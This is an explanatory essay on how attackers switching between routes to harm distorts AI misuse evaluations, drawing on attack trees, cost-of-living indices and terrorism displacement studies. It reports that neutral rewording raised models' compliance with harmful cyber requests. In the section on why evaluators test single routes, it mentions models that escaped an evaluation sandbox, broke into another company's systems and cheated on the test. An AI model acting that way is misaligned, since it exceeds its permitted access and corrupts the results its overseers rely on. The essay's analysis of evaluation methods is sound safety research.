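# Substitution Between Routes to Harm in AI Misuse Evaluation

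## What a misuse evaluation tests

A misuse evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone who wants to cause serious harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. Most tests concern either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers use the results to help decide about release. Many large developers have published safety policies that work as if-then commitments. If a model's measured capability in one of these fields crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards (measures that prevent or hinder misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests), limits who may use the model, or withholds it.

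Zhang (2026) distinguishes three evaluation methods in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. In automated assessments, the model answers questions or works through computer tasks with little human oversight. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. In uplift trials, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

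A misuse evaluation needs a plan of attack to test. Its designers must decide who the attacker is and how he means to reach his goal, then build a task that resembles part of that plan. A real attacker can switch to another plan, tool or AI model. This is called substitution, and it limits what a test of one plan can show about the harm.

### From threat model to verdict

The plan of attack is part of a threat model, which describes who attacks, with what resources, by which route and to what end. Some developers' threat models are much more detailed than others. Zhang collected the phrases describing attackers from twelve developers' safety policies, as they stood in April 2026. The company Magic described a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and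 four described no attacker. The phrases deal mostly with skill, schooling and resources, and none covers what the attacker does if the first plan fails.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the usually implicit reasoning that leads from a threat model to a release decision. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into threat models, each with an actor, a kind of attack and a target. For each threat model, evaluators choose proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The evaluators then estimate what people of different skill levels score without the model. If the model cannot raise a technical non-expert's score to that of a cybersecurity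 apprentice, they conclude that this threat model gives no cause for concern. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe the same practice at Google DeepMind, where failure on the proxy tasks counts as evidence that a model needs no special protection against misuse.

The proxy task may be a poor stand-in for the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar tasks are and requiring proxies to predict results on similar tasks before anyone extends the findings to less similar ones. The suggested threshold is low: an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the results. The check also covers only the similarity between tasks, not whether an attacker would need to perform the dangerous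 one.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) follows one result from threat model to verdict for large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chat assistants. The threat model was an attacker with some technical knowledge who asks an ordinary chat assistant everyday questions, a use that developers had already documented. For the proxy task, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 prompts, each asking for help with one small technical job taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. They ran the prompts five times on each of three models and counted how often a model answered instead of refusing and how often the answer was correct.

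| Model | Answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk from these models moderate, even though the models almost never refused and two of them were right about half the time. They argued that risk depends on how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage would follow, and that a benchmark measures only part of the first. So they asked whether the assistant would make attacks much cheaper, let one person attack many more targets, enable beginners to carry out attacks, or help attackers get past defences. They found modest gains in speed and learning, no dramatic gain in scale, and no reason to expect a change in evasion. A complete novice still could not carry out an attack from start to finish.

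That verdict is a judgement, since they measured neither adoption nor damage. Their prompts covered only nine of the twelve categories of attacker behaviour in their tally, and one of the three missing categories was first getting into a target's system. They tested models from 2024 or earlier and expected accuracy to rise. They wrote that a much more accurate open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) with its safety training removed might worry them more. The scores are now out of date, but reaching a verdict from new ones would still require an argument about what attackers do with the capability.

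### Routes, stages and bottlenecks

A harmless example introduces the vocabulary. The owner of a building has locked her keys inside. To get in, she can fetch the spare key from a neighbour (Route A), call the caretaker (Route B), or wait for a tenant to come home (Route C).

A route is a complete way of getting from an actor's starting resources to a given harm or, in this example, from the pavement to the hallway. A stage is one step in a route. On Route A, the owner must find the neighbour's number, reach him, and collect the key. A bottleneck is a stage that stops or delays most attempts. If the neighbour is seldom at home, reaching him is the bottleneck, and an AI assistant that finds his number in a second instead of a minute makes almost no difference to whether or when the owner gets in.

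Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm when an AI system is added to the other means available. Suppose the owner gets inside within the hour four times in ten by her ordinary means, and seven times in ten when she also has the assistant. The uplift is 30 percentage points. It depends on her as much as on the assistant, because an owner who knows the neighbour's number by heart gains less. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares uplift to adding rungs to a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few, and whether the actor reaches the top depends on which are still missing.

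Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing alternatives, including other models, already make possible. If a free assistant from another company would also have brought the owner to seven in ten, the new assistant adds no marginal risk. Comparing her only with an owner who had no assistant would still show an uplift of three in ten. The choice of alternatives for the comparison is disputed.

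Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people, shows how a bottleneck can make a test result a poor guide to real harm. Several research teams found that language models write effective phishing emails. Yet, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out, the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count of attacks dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email is probably not the bottleneck in these operations. The evidence is thin because it is impossible to tell from such counts who or what wrote a message, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may be slow to adopt the tools. They also suspect that the studies chose the wrong proxy task. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that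 some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most credulous people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing an email sounds measures a quality those scammers don't want.

### Four kinds of switch

The locked-out owner can change her plan in four ways, and each has a counterpart in misuse.

- She can turn to a different means of reaching the goal, and call the caretaker (Route B) instead of the neighbour (Route A). An attacker who does this leaves the tested route altogether.
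- She can stay on Route A and use a different method at one stage, for example by ringing the neighbour's doorbell instead of phoning him. Goemans and colleagues want a separate evaluation for a case like this: an attacker with technical skills may build an automated agent around a model instead of chatting with it, and the agent may do better.
- She can put her question to a different AI model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to move towards open-weight models if these keep pace with closed ones, because their safeguards are easier to bypass.
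- She can use means that involve no AI, such as a paper address book. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, includes a reminder that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model would.

Even rewording a request can count as a change of method. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's study, the three models complied with 64 to 81% of the requests that revealed a malicious purpose and 90% or more of the neutral versions. An evaluator who tested only the openly malicious wording would have overestimated the safeguards.

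When people can switch routes, a test of only one route can understate or overstate how much an assistant helps them. If the assistant is useless on Route A but can tell the owner how to reach the caretaker, a test of Route A understates its help to her. If it is excellent on Route A but the caretaker always answers his phone, the test overstates the assistant's importance, because she would have got in anyway.

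### The step from one route to the harm

A test on Route A shows roughly how much a model helped a particular kind of actor with one stage of that route under the test conditions. The release decision depends on whether making the model available seriously raises the chance of the harm by any route. To draw that conclusion from the test, an evaluator also needs a premise about the untested routes.

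Goemans and colleagues say that developers should test at least the "easiest" threat models, meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model cannot help even with these, they argue, another area of high concern is unlikely to exist. This rule saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that a model that fails on a less demanding route will also fail on a more demanding one. That assumption can be wrong if, for example, Route A requires less skill than Route B but its bottleneck is a physical object that no model can supply, while the bottleneck on Route B is a calculation that the model does well. The model would then fail the test on Route A but help a good deal on Route B. NIST similarly warns in its draft that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about performance on another, even when the two appear related.

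Goemans and colleagues list as an open problem that it often remains unclear whether a developer has found all the relevant threat models. They think coping with this uncertainty is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

### Why evaluators still test single routes

The most obvious reason not to test every route is the work involved. Each route needs its own experts, tasks and estimates of what people can do unaided. The experts are scarce, and in some fields they guard their knowledge closely. Testing three routes with three kinds of attacker and two test set-ups already takes eighteen evaluations.

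The most informative test would be to let people try to cause the harm and see who succeeds, but that would be too dangerous. Shah and colleagues give the example of a biological weapon. Evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps him pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. A fixed task also lets evaluators vet in advance what participants will do, which they couldn't do if participants were told to reach the goal by any means. Even fixed tasks can go wrong when the model acts on its own. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

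Evaluators also fix the route to get a controlled measurement. They measure what a model contributes by comparing people who have it with people who do not, on the same task and with the same scoring. If the first group drifts towards Route B while the second stays on Route A, the difference between their results combines the model's help with the effect of the choice of route. Fixing the route removes that problem, but the data then cannot show which route people would have chosen.

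Some researchers would defend narrow capability tests even where the link to real attacks is weak, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing serves as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda grant that frameworks like theirs miss things, but reply that researchers with limited time must still choose what to test, and should do so by likely impact.

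A narrow test can also be efficient. According to NIST's draft, weak performance on one step can strongly indicate that a model will do badly on the whole chain of tasks. If every known route to the harm includes that step, a poor result bears on all of them, but if only Route A includes it, the result doesn't bear on Routes B and C in this way. In either case, the result concerns what the tested model can do, and an attacker may still complete the step with another model or without AI.

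## How switching changes the measured risk

The error in a single-route test of a model's risk depends on what the attacker would have done without the model and what he does once he has it. A simple calculation gives the size and direction of this error. The figures for Routes A, B and C are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Stages multiply, routes compete

The method comes from computer security. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed drawing the possible attacks on a system as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the root. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so Schneier joins them with an OR. When the attacker needs several things, Schneier joins them with an AND. For example, to overhear the combination, the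 attacker must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination. The analyst assigns a cost to each basic action and works up to the goal. An AND costs the sum of its parts, while an OR costs as much as its cheapest branch because the attacker needs only one.

A route is one way through such a tree, and AND connects its stages, so all of them must succeed. When the figures are probabilities instead of costs, the analyst multiplies them. Suppose that on Route A, planning succeeds 50% of the time, acquisition 25%, and execution 80%. The whole route then succeeds 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 10% of the time. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same product in a model of cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They point out that the product is valid as long as each figure is the chance of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones.

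Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, help raises the chance of success most at the bottleneck, the step least likely to succeed. On Route A, perfect help with planning would raise that chance from 10% to 20%. Perfect help with acquisition, the bottleneck, would raise it to 40%, while perfect help with execution would raise it only to 12.5%.

An attacker who knows the odds and can make only one attempt takes the route with the best chance. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) formalizes this by multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each attack, then taking the maximum across attacks. In the paper's example, a thief has two routes to a PIN code. One is a single step with a 7% chance of success, and the other has two steps with chances of 95% and 1%. The second route has just under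 a 1% chance of success, so the thief's best chance is 7%. A tool that made the 95% step certain would leave that figure unchanged.

Now let p be a route's chance of success without the AI model and q its chance with it. The p figures include the help that people already get from search engines, open documents and ordinary software, the baseline in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. The attacker's true uplift is

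max(q) − max(p),

which is the chance of success on the best route with AI, minus the chance on the best route without it. The two may be different routes.

### What a test of one route reports

In both of the following cases, the attacker starts with a 10% chance on Route A, 4% on Route B and 2% on Route C.

| | Without AI | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Route B | 4% | 25% | 4% |
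| Route C | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Best route | A, 10% | B, 25% | A, 10% |
| True uplift | | 15 points | 0 points |

In Case 1, the model doesn't help on Route A but raises the chance of success on Route B from 4% to 25%. Without AI, the attacker would take Route A, where his chance is 10%. With AI, he switches to Route B and gains 15 points. An evaluator who tests only Route A would report no uplift, and one who tests only Route B would report 21 points, which is too high because the attacker would not have taken Route B without AI.

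In Case 2, the model quadruples the attacker's chance of success on Route C, and a test of that route measures an uplift of 6 points. But his true uplift is zero, because Route A still gives him a better chance.

Suppose a developer had decided to add safeguards if a test showed an uplift of at least 5 points. Testing Route A in Case 1 would lead the developer to leave a dangerous model without safeguards, and testing Route C in Case 2 would lead it to restrict a model that gave this attacker no uplift.

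### When a partial test gives a minimum

Evaluators can seldom test every route, so it helps to know which partial tests err in a predictable direction. Assume that they measure each tested route accurately and compare the best tested route with AI to the best tested route without it. The attacker chooses from all routes. Subtracting one uplift from the other gives

true uplift − measured uplift = (best q of all routes − best q of tested routes) − (best p of all routes − best p of tested routes).

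Neither bracket can be negative, because the best of all the routes is at least as good as the best of some of them. The first bracket is positive if the evaluators missed the best route with AI, and the second if they missed the best route without it.

If the tested set contains the best baseline route, the second bracket is zero and the measured uplift cannot exceed the true uplift. Evaluators who find an uplift of 8 points then know that the true uplift is at least 8 points, however many routes they left out. A finding of zero is much less useful, as Case 1 shows.

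If the tested routes don't include the best baseline route, the measured uplift can be too high or too low. In Case 2, testing Route C alone shows an uplift of 6 points when the true uplift is zero. If the model had also raised Route B to 25%, the same test would still show 6 points, but the true uplift would be 15.

Conversely, if the tested set contains the best route with AI, the first bracket is zero and the true uplift is at most the measured uplift. In Case 1, the true uplift of 15 points lies between the 0 measured on Route A and the 21 measured on Route B.

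Switching between routes is a problem for the inability arguments that Goemans and colleagues describe, which use a model's poor score to argue that it is safe. These arguments need an upper bound on the risk. Evaluators may be able to identify from past attacks the route that works best without the new model, but testing that route gives only a lower bound. To get an upper bound, they would have to include the route on which an attacker does best with the new model, and they cannot be sure which route that is until they have tested the others or found another reason to rule them out.

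### The same error in price indices

Government statisticians faced this problem long ago when they measured the cost of living. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) describes two approaches. A fixed-basket index compares the cost of the same goods at old and new prices. A cost-of-living index compares the cost of maintaining the same standard of living, whichever goods that takes. *The commodity substitution effect in CPI data, 1982-91* (Aizcorbe and Jackman, 1993) defines the second as a ratio of minimum expenditures in two price situations. The household chooses its goods again at the new prices, just as an attacker chooses a route again when a new model appears.

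A commuter pays $2 for the bus and could take the train for $3. If the bus fare rises to $5, a price index whose basket is one bus ride rises by 150%. If she doesn't mind how she travels, she takes the train and pays only 50% more. The difference between these two increases is called substitution bias. It has a fixed direction when the basket holds the goods people bought before the change, as the National Research Council explains. Enough money to buy the old basket always maintains the old standard of living, but a different basket may now do so for less. An index built on the old basket, known as a Laspeyres index, therefore sets an upper limit on the rise in the cost of living.

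Now suppose that the bus fare stays at $2 and the train fare falls to $1. The commuter switches to the train and pays half as much, but the basket index does not change. The same thing happens in Case 1, where a test of the old best route misses the increase in the attacker's chance of success.

A Paasche index uses the basket of goods people buy after the change, which corresponds to testing Route B in Case 1. The parallel is not exact, because the two price indices bound different measures, one for the old standard of living and one for the new, so a single true figure need not lie between them. The best-route model has only one true uplift, which lies between the results of the two tests.

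Substitution bias tends to make the US Consumer Price Index overstate increases in the cost of living. *Re-examining the Cost-of-Living Index and the Biases of Price Indices* (Dumagan and Mount, 1997) reports that an official commission put this bias at 0.40 percentage points a year and the bias from new products and changes in quality at 0.60. In misuse evaluation, the counterpart of a new product is a route that is not on the evaluator's list. Nobody can apply these figures to misuse, but they are a reason not to assume that switching among known routes is the larger part of the problem.

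Since August 2002, US statisticians have published a chained index that aims to be free of substitution bias, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Chained Consumer Price Index* (2013). Indices that better account for substitution use data on what people bought both before and after prices changed, and the National Research Council notes that these data arrive later than the prices. Evaluators have a harder version of this problem because when they test a model before release, no attacker has yet had the chance to choose a route with its help.

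### When attackers do not all choose the best route

The best-route formula assumes that every attacker finds and takes the best option. A logit model, a standard tool for studying choices, relaxes this assumption. It gives each route a value v, which can reflect cost and risk as well as the chance of success. The share of attackers who take a route is proportional to exp(v/t), where t controls how closely they follow the values. Almost all attackers take the highest-value route when t is near zero, but they spread almost evenly across the routes when t is very large.

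The value of having the whole set of routes to choose from is

t log Σ exp(v/t),

where the sum runs over all the routes. Apart from a constant and a conversion into money, this is the formula that *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from New York University's business school, gives for consumer surplus, the benefit people get from their options.

If t is 1 and two routes have values of 2 and 0, about 88% of attackers take the first route and 12% the second. Suppose an AI model then raises the value of the second route by 3. An evaluator who tests both routes but weights the results by how often attackers used each one in the past multiplies 3 by 0.12 and reports a gain of 0.36. The formula gives 1.19, more than three times as much.

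The difference arises because attackers switch routes. As the second route improves, its share rises from 12% to 73%, but the evaluator's weight stays at 12%. Using the new shares would overstate the gain, at 2.19, by counting the full improvement of 3 for everyone on the second route, when most of them gave up a route worth 2 to use it. The true gain always lies between the estimates based on the old and new shares, because each small improvement adds value in proportion to the route's share at that moment, and that share rises as the route improves.

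When t is close to zero, the formula gives a gain of 1, the difference between the old and new best values, while the old weights give almost no gain. When t is very large, attackers split evenly whatever the values are, and both methods give 1.5. Using the old weights therefore causes error only to the extent that attackers respond to the change.

The formula makes the debatable assumption that an attacker who takes the lower-value route has good reasons the analyst can't see, such as a useful contact. If he is mistaken instead, the better measure is the average value of the routes attackers actually take. That average rises from 1.76 to 2.73, and the gain of 0.97 is still well above 0.36. None of these figures is a probability, and applying the model to real attackers would require estimating t from their choices.

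Attackers also differ in which route is best for them. Schneier points out that skill, access, money and willingness to take risks determine which parts of an attack tree matter for a given attacker. Averaging across attackers before comparing routes can hide these differences and understate the risk. Suppose half of all attackers have a 20% chance of success on Route A and none on Route B, and the other half have the reverse. The average is 10% on each route, so the best-route formula gives 10%, even though every attacker has a 20% chance on the route he would choose. An analyst should apply the formula to each kind of attacker first and then average the results.

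### Hidden routes, costly switches and second attempts

The model so far assumes that the evaluator and the attacker know all the routes. Schneier advises analysts to hand their attack tree to someone else, who adds whatever they missed, and to repeat this over several months if necessary. He admits that they may still have forgotten an attack. The attacker's list can also be incomplete, which creates a kind of uplift that a fixed-route test cannot detect. For example, an attacker might know only Route A, which gives him a 10% chance of success, while Route B would give him 25% with or without AI. An AI model could then raise his chance by 15 percentage points just by telling him about Route B. In a trial that assigned everyone to Route B, participants with the AI model would do no better than those without it.

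The model also assumes that attackers lose nothing by switching. In Case 1, an attacker who has already spent his money on Route A may do worse on Route B than one who is starting afresh. If his chance of success on Route B is 16% instead of 25%, his uplift is 6 points. If it is below 10%, he stays on Route A, and the test of that route measures his uplift correctly. A fixed-route test is therefore more accurate for an attacker who has committed to a route than for one who is still planning, and how much this matters depends on how readily real attackers switch.

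Some risk models deliberately leave out mid-course switching. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break each scenario into stages that experts can estimate. To keep the models manageable, they avoid stages where different outcomes would lead to different attack paths. This makes each estimate easier, but a modeled attacker who fails at a stage cannot switch to another route.

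The third assumption, that the attacker makes only one attempt, produces the zero in Case 2. For a stage that an attacker can pass by either of two methods, Anterola and colleagues instead calculate the chance that at least one works as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances for each method. Extended to an attacker who tries Routes A, B and C in turn, the formula gives him a 15.3% chance of success without AI, 33.9% in Case 1 and 20.5% in Case 2. The uplift is now 18.5 points in Case 1 and 5.2 points in Case 2. The Case 2 uplift is no longer zero because the attacker can use the improved Route C as a fallback, and it is close to the 6 points reported in the test of Route C.

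These figures are probably too high for most real attackers. They assume that a failed attempt neither uses up resources nor gets the attacker caught, and that failure on one route doesn't change the chance of success on the next. The second assumption is false when routes share a stage, since an attacker who cannot pass that stage fails on all of them. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that shared steps also distort cost calculations. In one of their trees, the attacker must satisfy two conditions, and a single step costing 2 satisfies both. The usual bottom-up calculation counts that step twice and gives a total of 4 instead of 2.

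Speed can matter more than the choice of route. Suppose an attempt on any route takes a year without AI. On Route C, the model cuts this to a month and raises the chance of success to 8%. Route A still offers 10% per attempt, so the best-route formula gives an uplift of zero. But an attacker making twelve independent attempts on Route C in a year has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Cheaper routes bring in new attackers

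The analysis so far assumes that the attacker would have attacked anyway. A cheaper or easier route can also lead people to attempt an attack when they would otherwise have done nothing, and comparing success rates does not count these extra attempts.

In Case 2, a newcomer who lacks the resources for Route A or Route B has only Route C. He may decide not to try it at a 2% chance of success but to try it at 8%. In that case, his chance of causing the harm rises by 8 percentage points, from zero to 8%. That is more than the 6 points measured in the test of Route C and far more than the zero that the best-route formula gives for an established attacker.

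Newcomers can make a more dangerous model look less dangerous if analysts look only at the average success rate. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a year and succeed 10% of the time, causing ten harmful events. A new model then attracts 400 less skilled people, who also make one attempt each, succeed 5% of the time and cause another twenty events. The number of harmful events triples, while the average success rate falls from 10% to 6%.

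Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. In their main cyber calculation, AI increases the number of attempts and, for the three least capable of their five tiers of attacker, also the chance of success. The harm per success stays fixed. They chose the values themselves and present them as illustrations. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI may both strengthen the incentive to attack and speed attackers up. With either method, the analyst has to separate new attackers from those who have only switched routes, or the total will count some attackers twice.

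Some evidence, based on judgement, suggests that the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattack scenarios and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. The AI systems of the time increased total risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor was the most important across the scenarios. Most of the estimates came from language models used in place of experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For one scenario, they also asked nine human experts, who disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. Some of this difference is expected,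 since a probability cannot exceed 1 and the other quantities have no such limit. Still, an analyst who wants to include new attackers in the calculation will find little agreement on how many to add.

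## Whether attackers switch

The best-route formula assumes that an attacker moves as soon as another route offers better odds. Real attackers may be slower, less well informed or more attached to one method. Most of the evidence on what they do comes from studies of terrorism and ordinary crime that checked whether other kinds of attack became more common after protective measures made one kind harder.

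### Hijackings before and after 1973

The first recorded hijacking of a US airliner took place in May 1961. There were seven more by the end of 1967, and then 124 from 1968 to 1972, including failed attempts. From January 1973 the government made airlines search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. Hijackers struck once that year and ten times in the next three.

The economist William Landes studied this decline in hijackings in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978). The searches were only one possible cause. The share of hijackers caught within a year had already risen from 15% in 1968 to 60% in 1972. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, the hijackers' favourite destination, agreed to extradite or punish them. Some people also thought hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have passed anyway.

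Landes used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity moves with several others, to separate these causes. He measured the fad by the number of hijackings outside the United States. His estimates imply that the United States would have had 19 to 23 fewer hijackings from 1968 to 1972 if the fad had been half as strong, and 68 to 78 fewer if the chance of capture had been 80% instead of 45%. He then used data from before 1973 to forecast the number of hijackings without the searches or any further rise in the chance of capture. He forecast 41 to 60 more hijackings by late 1976 than the 11 that took place, though his closing summary gives the upper figure as 67.

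Landes estimated that the searches cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking they prevented. The cost of preventing an attack of any kind may have been higher, because he counted only hijackings. Someone who gave up on hijacking a plane and kidnapped a businessman instead would still count as a prevented hijacking.

His account does show hijackers reacting to news about what worked. In 1969, 96% of them tried to reach Cuba. The figure fell to 73%, 64% and 25% over the next three years, as word spread of how Cuba treated hijackers. In late 1971 a man using the alias D. B. Cooper escaped by parachute with a $200,000 ransom. Seventeen others tried to copy him, but all failed, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972.

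Whether a hijacker who was stopped would have turned to another crime must have depended on what he wanted. Until 1972 most hijackers wanted free passage to Cuba, which a kidnapping would not have given them.

### Following several kinds of attack at once

To detect a switch, researchers also have to count the other attacks. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, did this for transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve people or institutions from more than one country. They tested six policies on quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, using vector autoregression with intervention analysis.

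Intervention analysis on its own estimates a policy's effect on one kind of attack. The analyst predicts each quarter's count from earlier counts and adds a variable that equals 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. The shift associated with that variable is the estimated effect. Vector autoregression extends this to several kinds of attack by predicting each count from the recent counts of all of them, so the analyst can see whether one kind tends to rise when another falls.

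Suppose attackers use Route A eight times a quarter and Route B five times, and after a measure against Route A the counts settle at three and nine. Researchers who studied only Route A would credit the measure with preventing five attacks a quarter, even though the total across both routes fell by only one.

The method works poorly when events coincide. The airport searches and the treaty with Cuba began within six weeks of each other, so an analyst with quarterly counts can't separate their effects using the dates alone.

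Enders and Sandler found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a place and hold hostages. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, attribute the switch to similar rewards. A hijacking and a kidnapping can both bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity.

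The results for embassies were similar. Fortifying them reduced barricade missions in the long run and increased assassinations. A later paper, *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001), adds that the attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, whereas the assassins killed staff who had left the secure grounds. Switching can therefore increase the harm even if the number of attacks stays the same.

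The 2001 paper also sets out the theory behind these results. A terrorist group has limited resources and divides them among different kinds of attack until the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If a government makes one kind more expensive, the others become relatively cheaper and the group moves resources into them. If the government instead reduces the group's total resources, the group can mount fewer attacks of every kind.

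But the airport detectors also reduced what Enders and Sandler call diplomatic incidents, even though a detector does not protect diplomats outside the airport. They concluded that some kinds of attack are substitutes and others are complements. Two activities are complements if doing more of one makes the other more worthwhile, so a measure against one can reduce both.

*A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) reports little evidence across many conflicts that terrorism was replacing civil war, and more evidence that rebels were increasingly combining the two. It gives the example of the Tamil Tigers, who bombed the capital during Sri Lanka's civil war while fighting a conventional war in the north. The bombings forced the government to divert effort from the front to protect civilians. The best-route formula does not describe such a group, because the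 group gains from using two routes at once.

### How strong the terrorism evidence is

The available abstract of the 1993 study gives the directions of change but not the amounts. The best source for the amounts is *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006). The review located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven evaluated a countermeasure with at least moderate rigour, including the 1978 and 1993 studies. Together the seven contain 86 findings, each expressed as a change in the number of events per period, usually a quarter.

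| Measure | Outcome | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Airport screening | All findings | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All findings | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| Military retaliation, short run | All findings | +15.3 | +3.5 to +27.2 |

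Comparing the 6.3 with the 6.8 does not show that screening prevented nothing. Each figure is an average over findings about different outcomes, and some of those outcomes overlap, since one event can count both as an assassination and as an attack with a death. Lum and colleagues offer the pooled figures only as illustrations.

Walter Enders reached the stronger conclusion that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one and left the total unchanged, according to Bocchino's University of Alabama article about his work, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The pooled result is compatible with this, but also with a modest overall benefit.

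The seven studies are not fully independent. Five looked at airport screening, and four of those also counted other attacks. All four drew mainly on versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, compiled from press reports, and Enders, Sandler or their sometime co-author Jon Cauley co-wrote each one. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among four separate teams with separate data.

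Many of the people who stopped hijacking planes may not have been the people who carried out the additional kidnappings and assassinations. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), confirmed that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely. But when they separated hijackers by motive, the measures significantly reduced only the hijackings unrelated to terrorism.

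Brandt and Sandler (2009) found in *Hostage taking* that hijackings and kidnappings moved in opposite directions, as substitutes would, while hijackings and other hostage events moved together. The second correlation can have a common cause, such as a new conflict that increases every kind of attack, so it doesn't refute the 1993 result, but it makes barricade missions a less certain example of substitution than kidnappings.

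Later surveys still treat switching as a central problem. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, conclude that many countermeasures have unintended bad effects because attackers move elsewhere or the measures provoke a backlash. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler call attackers' shifts to other countries or other kinds of attack the primary drawback of defensive measures. Sandler is an author of both surveys and of much of the work they cover, so the surveys are not an independent check on that work.

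Other researchers think the field has focused too much on countermeasures. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) use the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to argue that public opinion and competition between groups also influence the choice of tactics. On this view, a group may change its method even when security measures haven't made the old one harder, so an analyst who attributes every change to security will overestimate displacement.

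CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that grades crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. That rating is correct, but it covers only hijackings. A reader could easily miss that the same page, further down, reports a rise in other attacks and no significant overall effect.

### Displacement in ordinary crime

Thefts and burglaries are much more common than hijackings, so criminologists have more cases to study. They distinguish several kinds of displacement. If a man steals bicycles outside a railway station and the station hires a guard, he can go to another station (spatial displacement), return after the guard has gone home (temporal), steal scooters instead (target), find a way to steal bicycles unnoticed (tactical), or turn to shoplifting (offence). If he gives up altogether, another thief may take his place, which criminologists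 call perpetrator displacement.

Thefts may instead fall at both entrances if thieves don't know that the guard covers only the north one. Criminologists call it diffusion of benefits when a measure reduces crime beyond the places or targets it protects.

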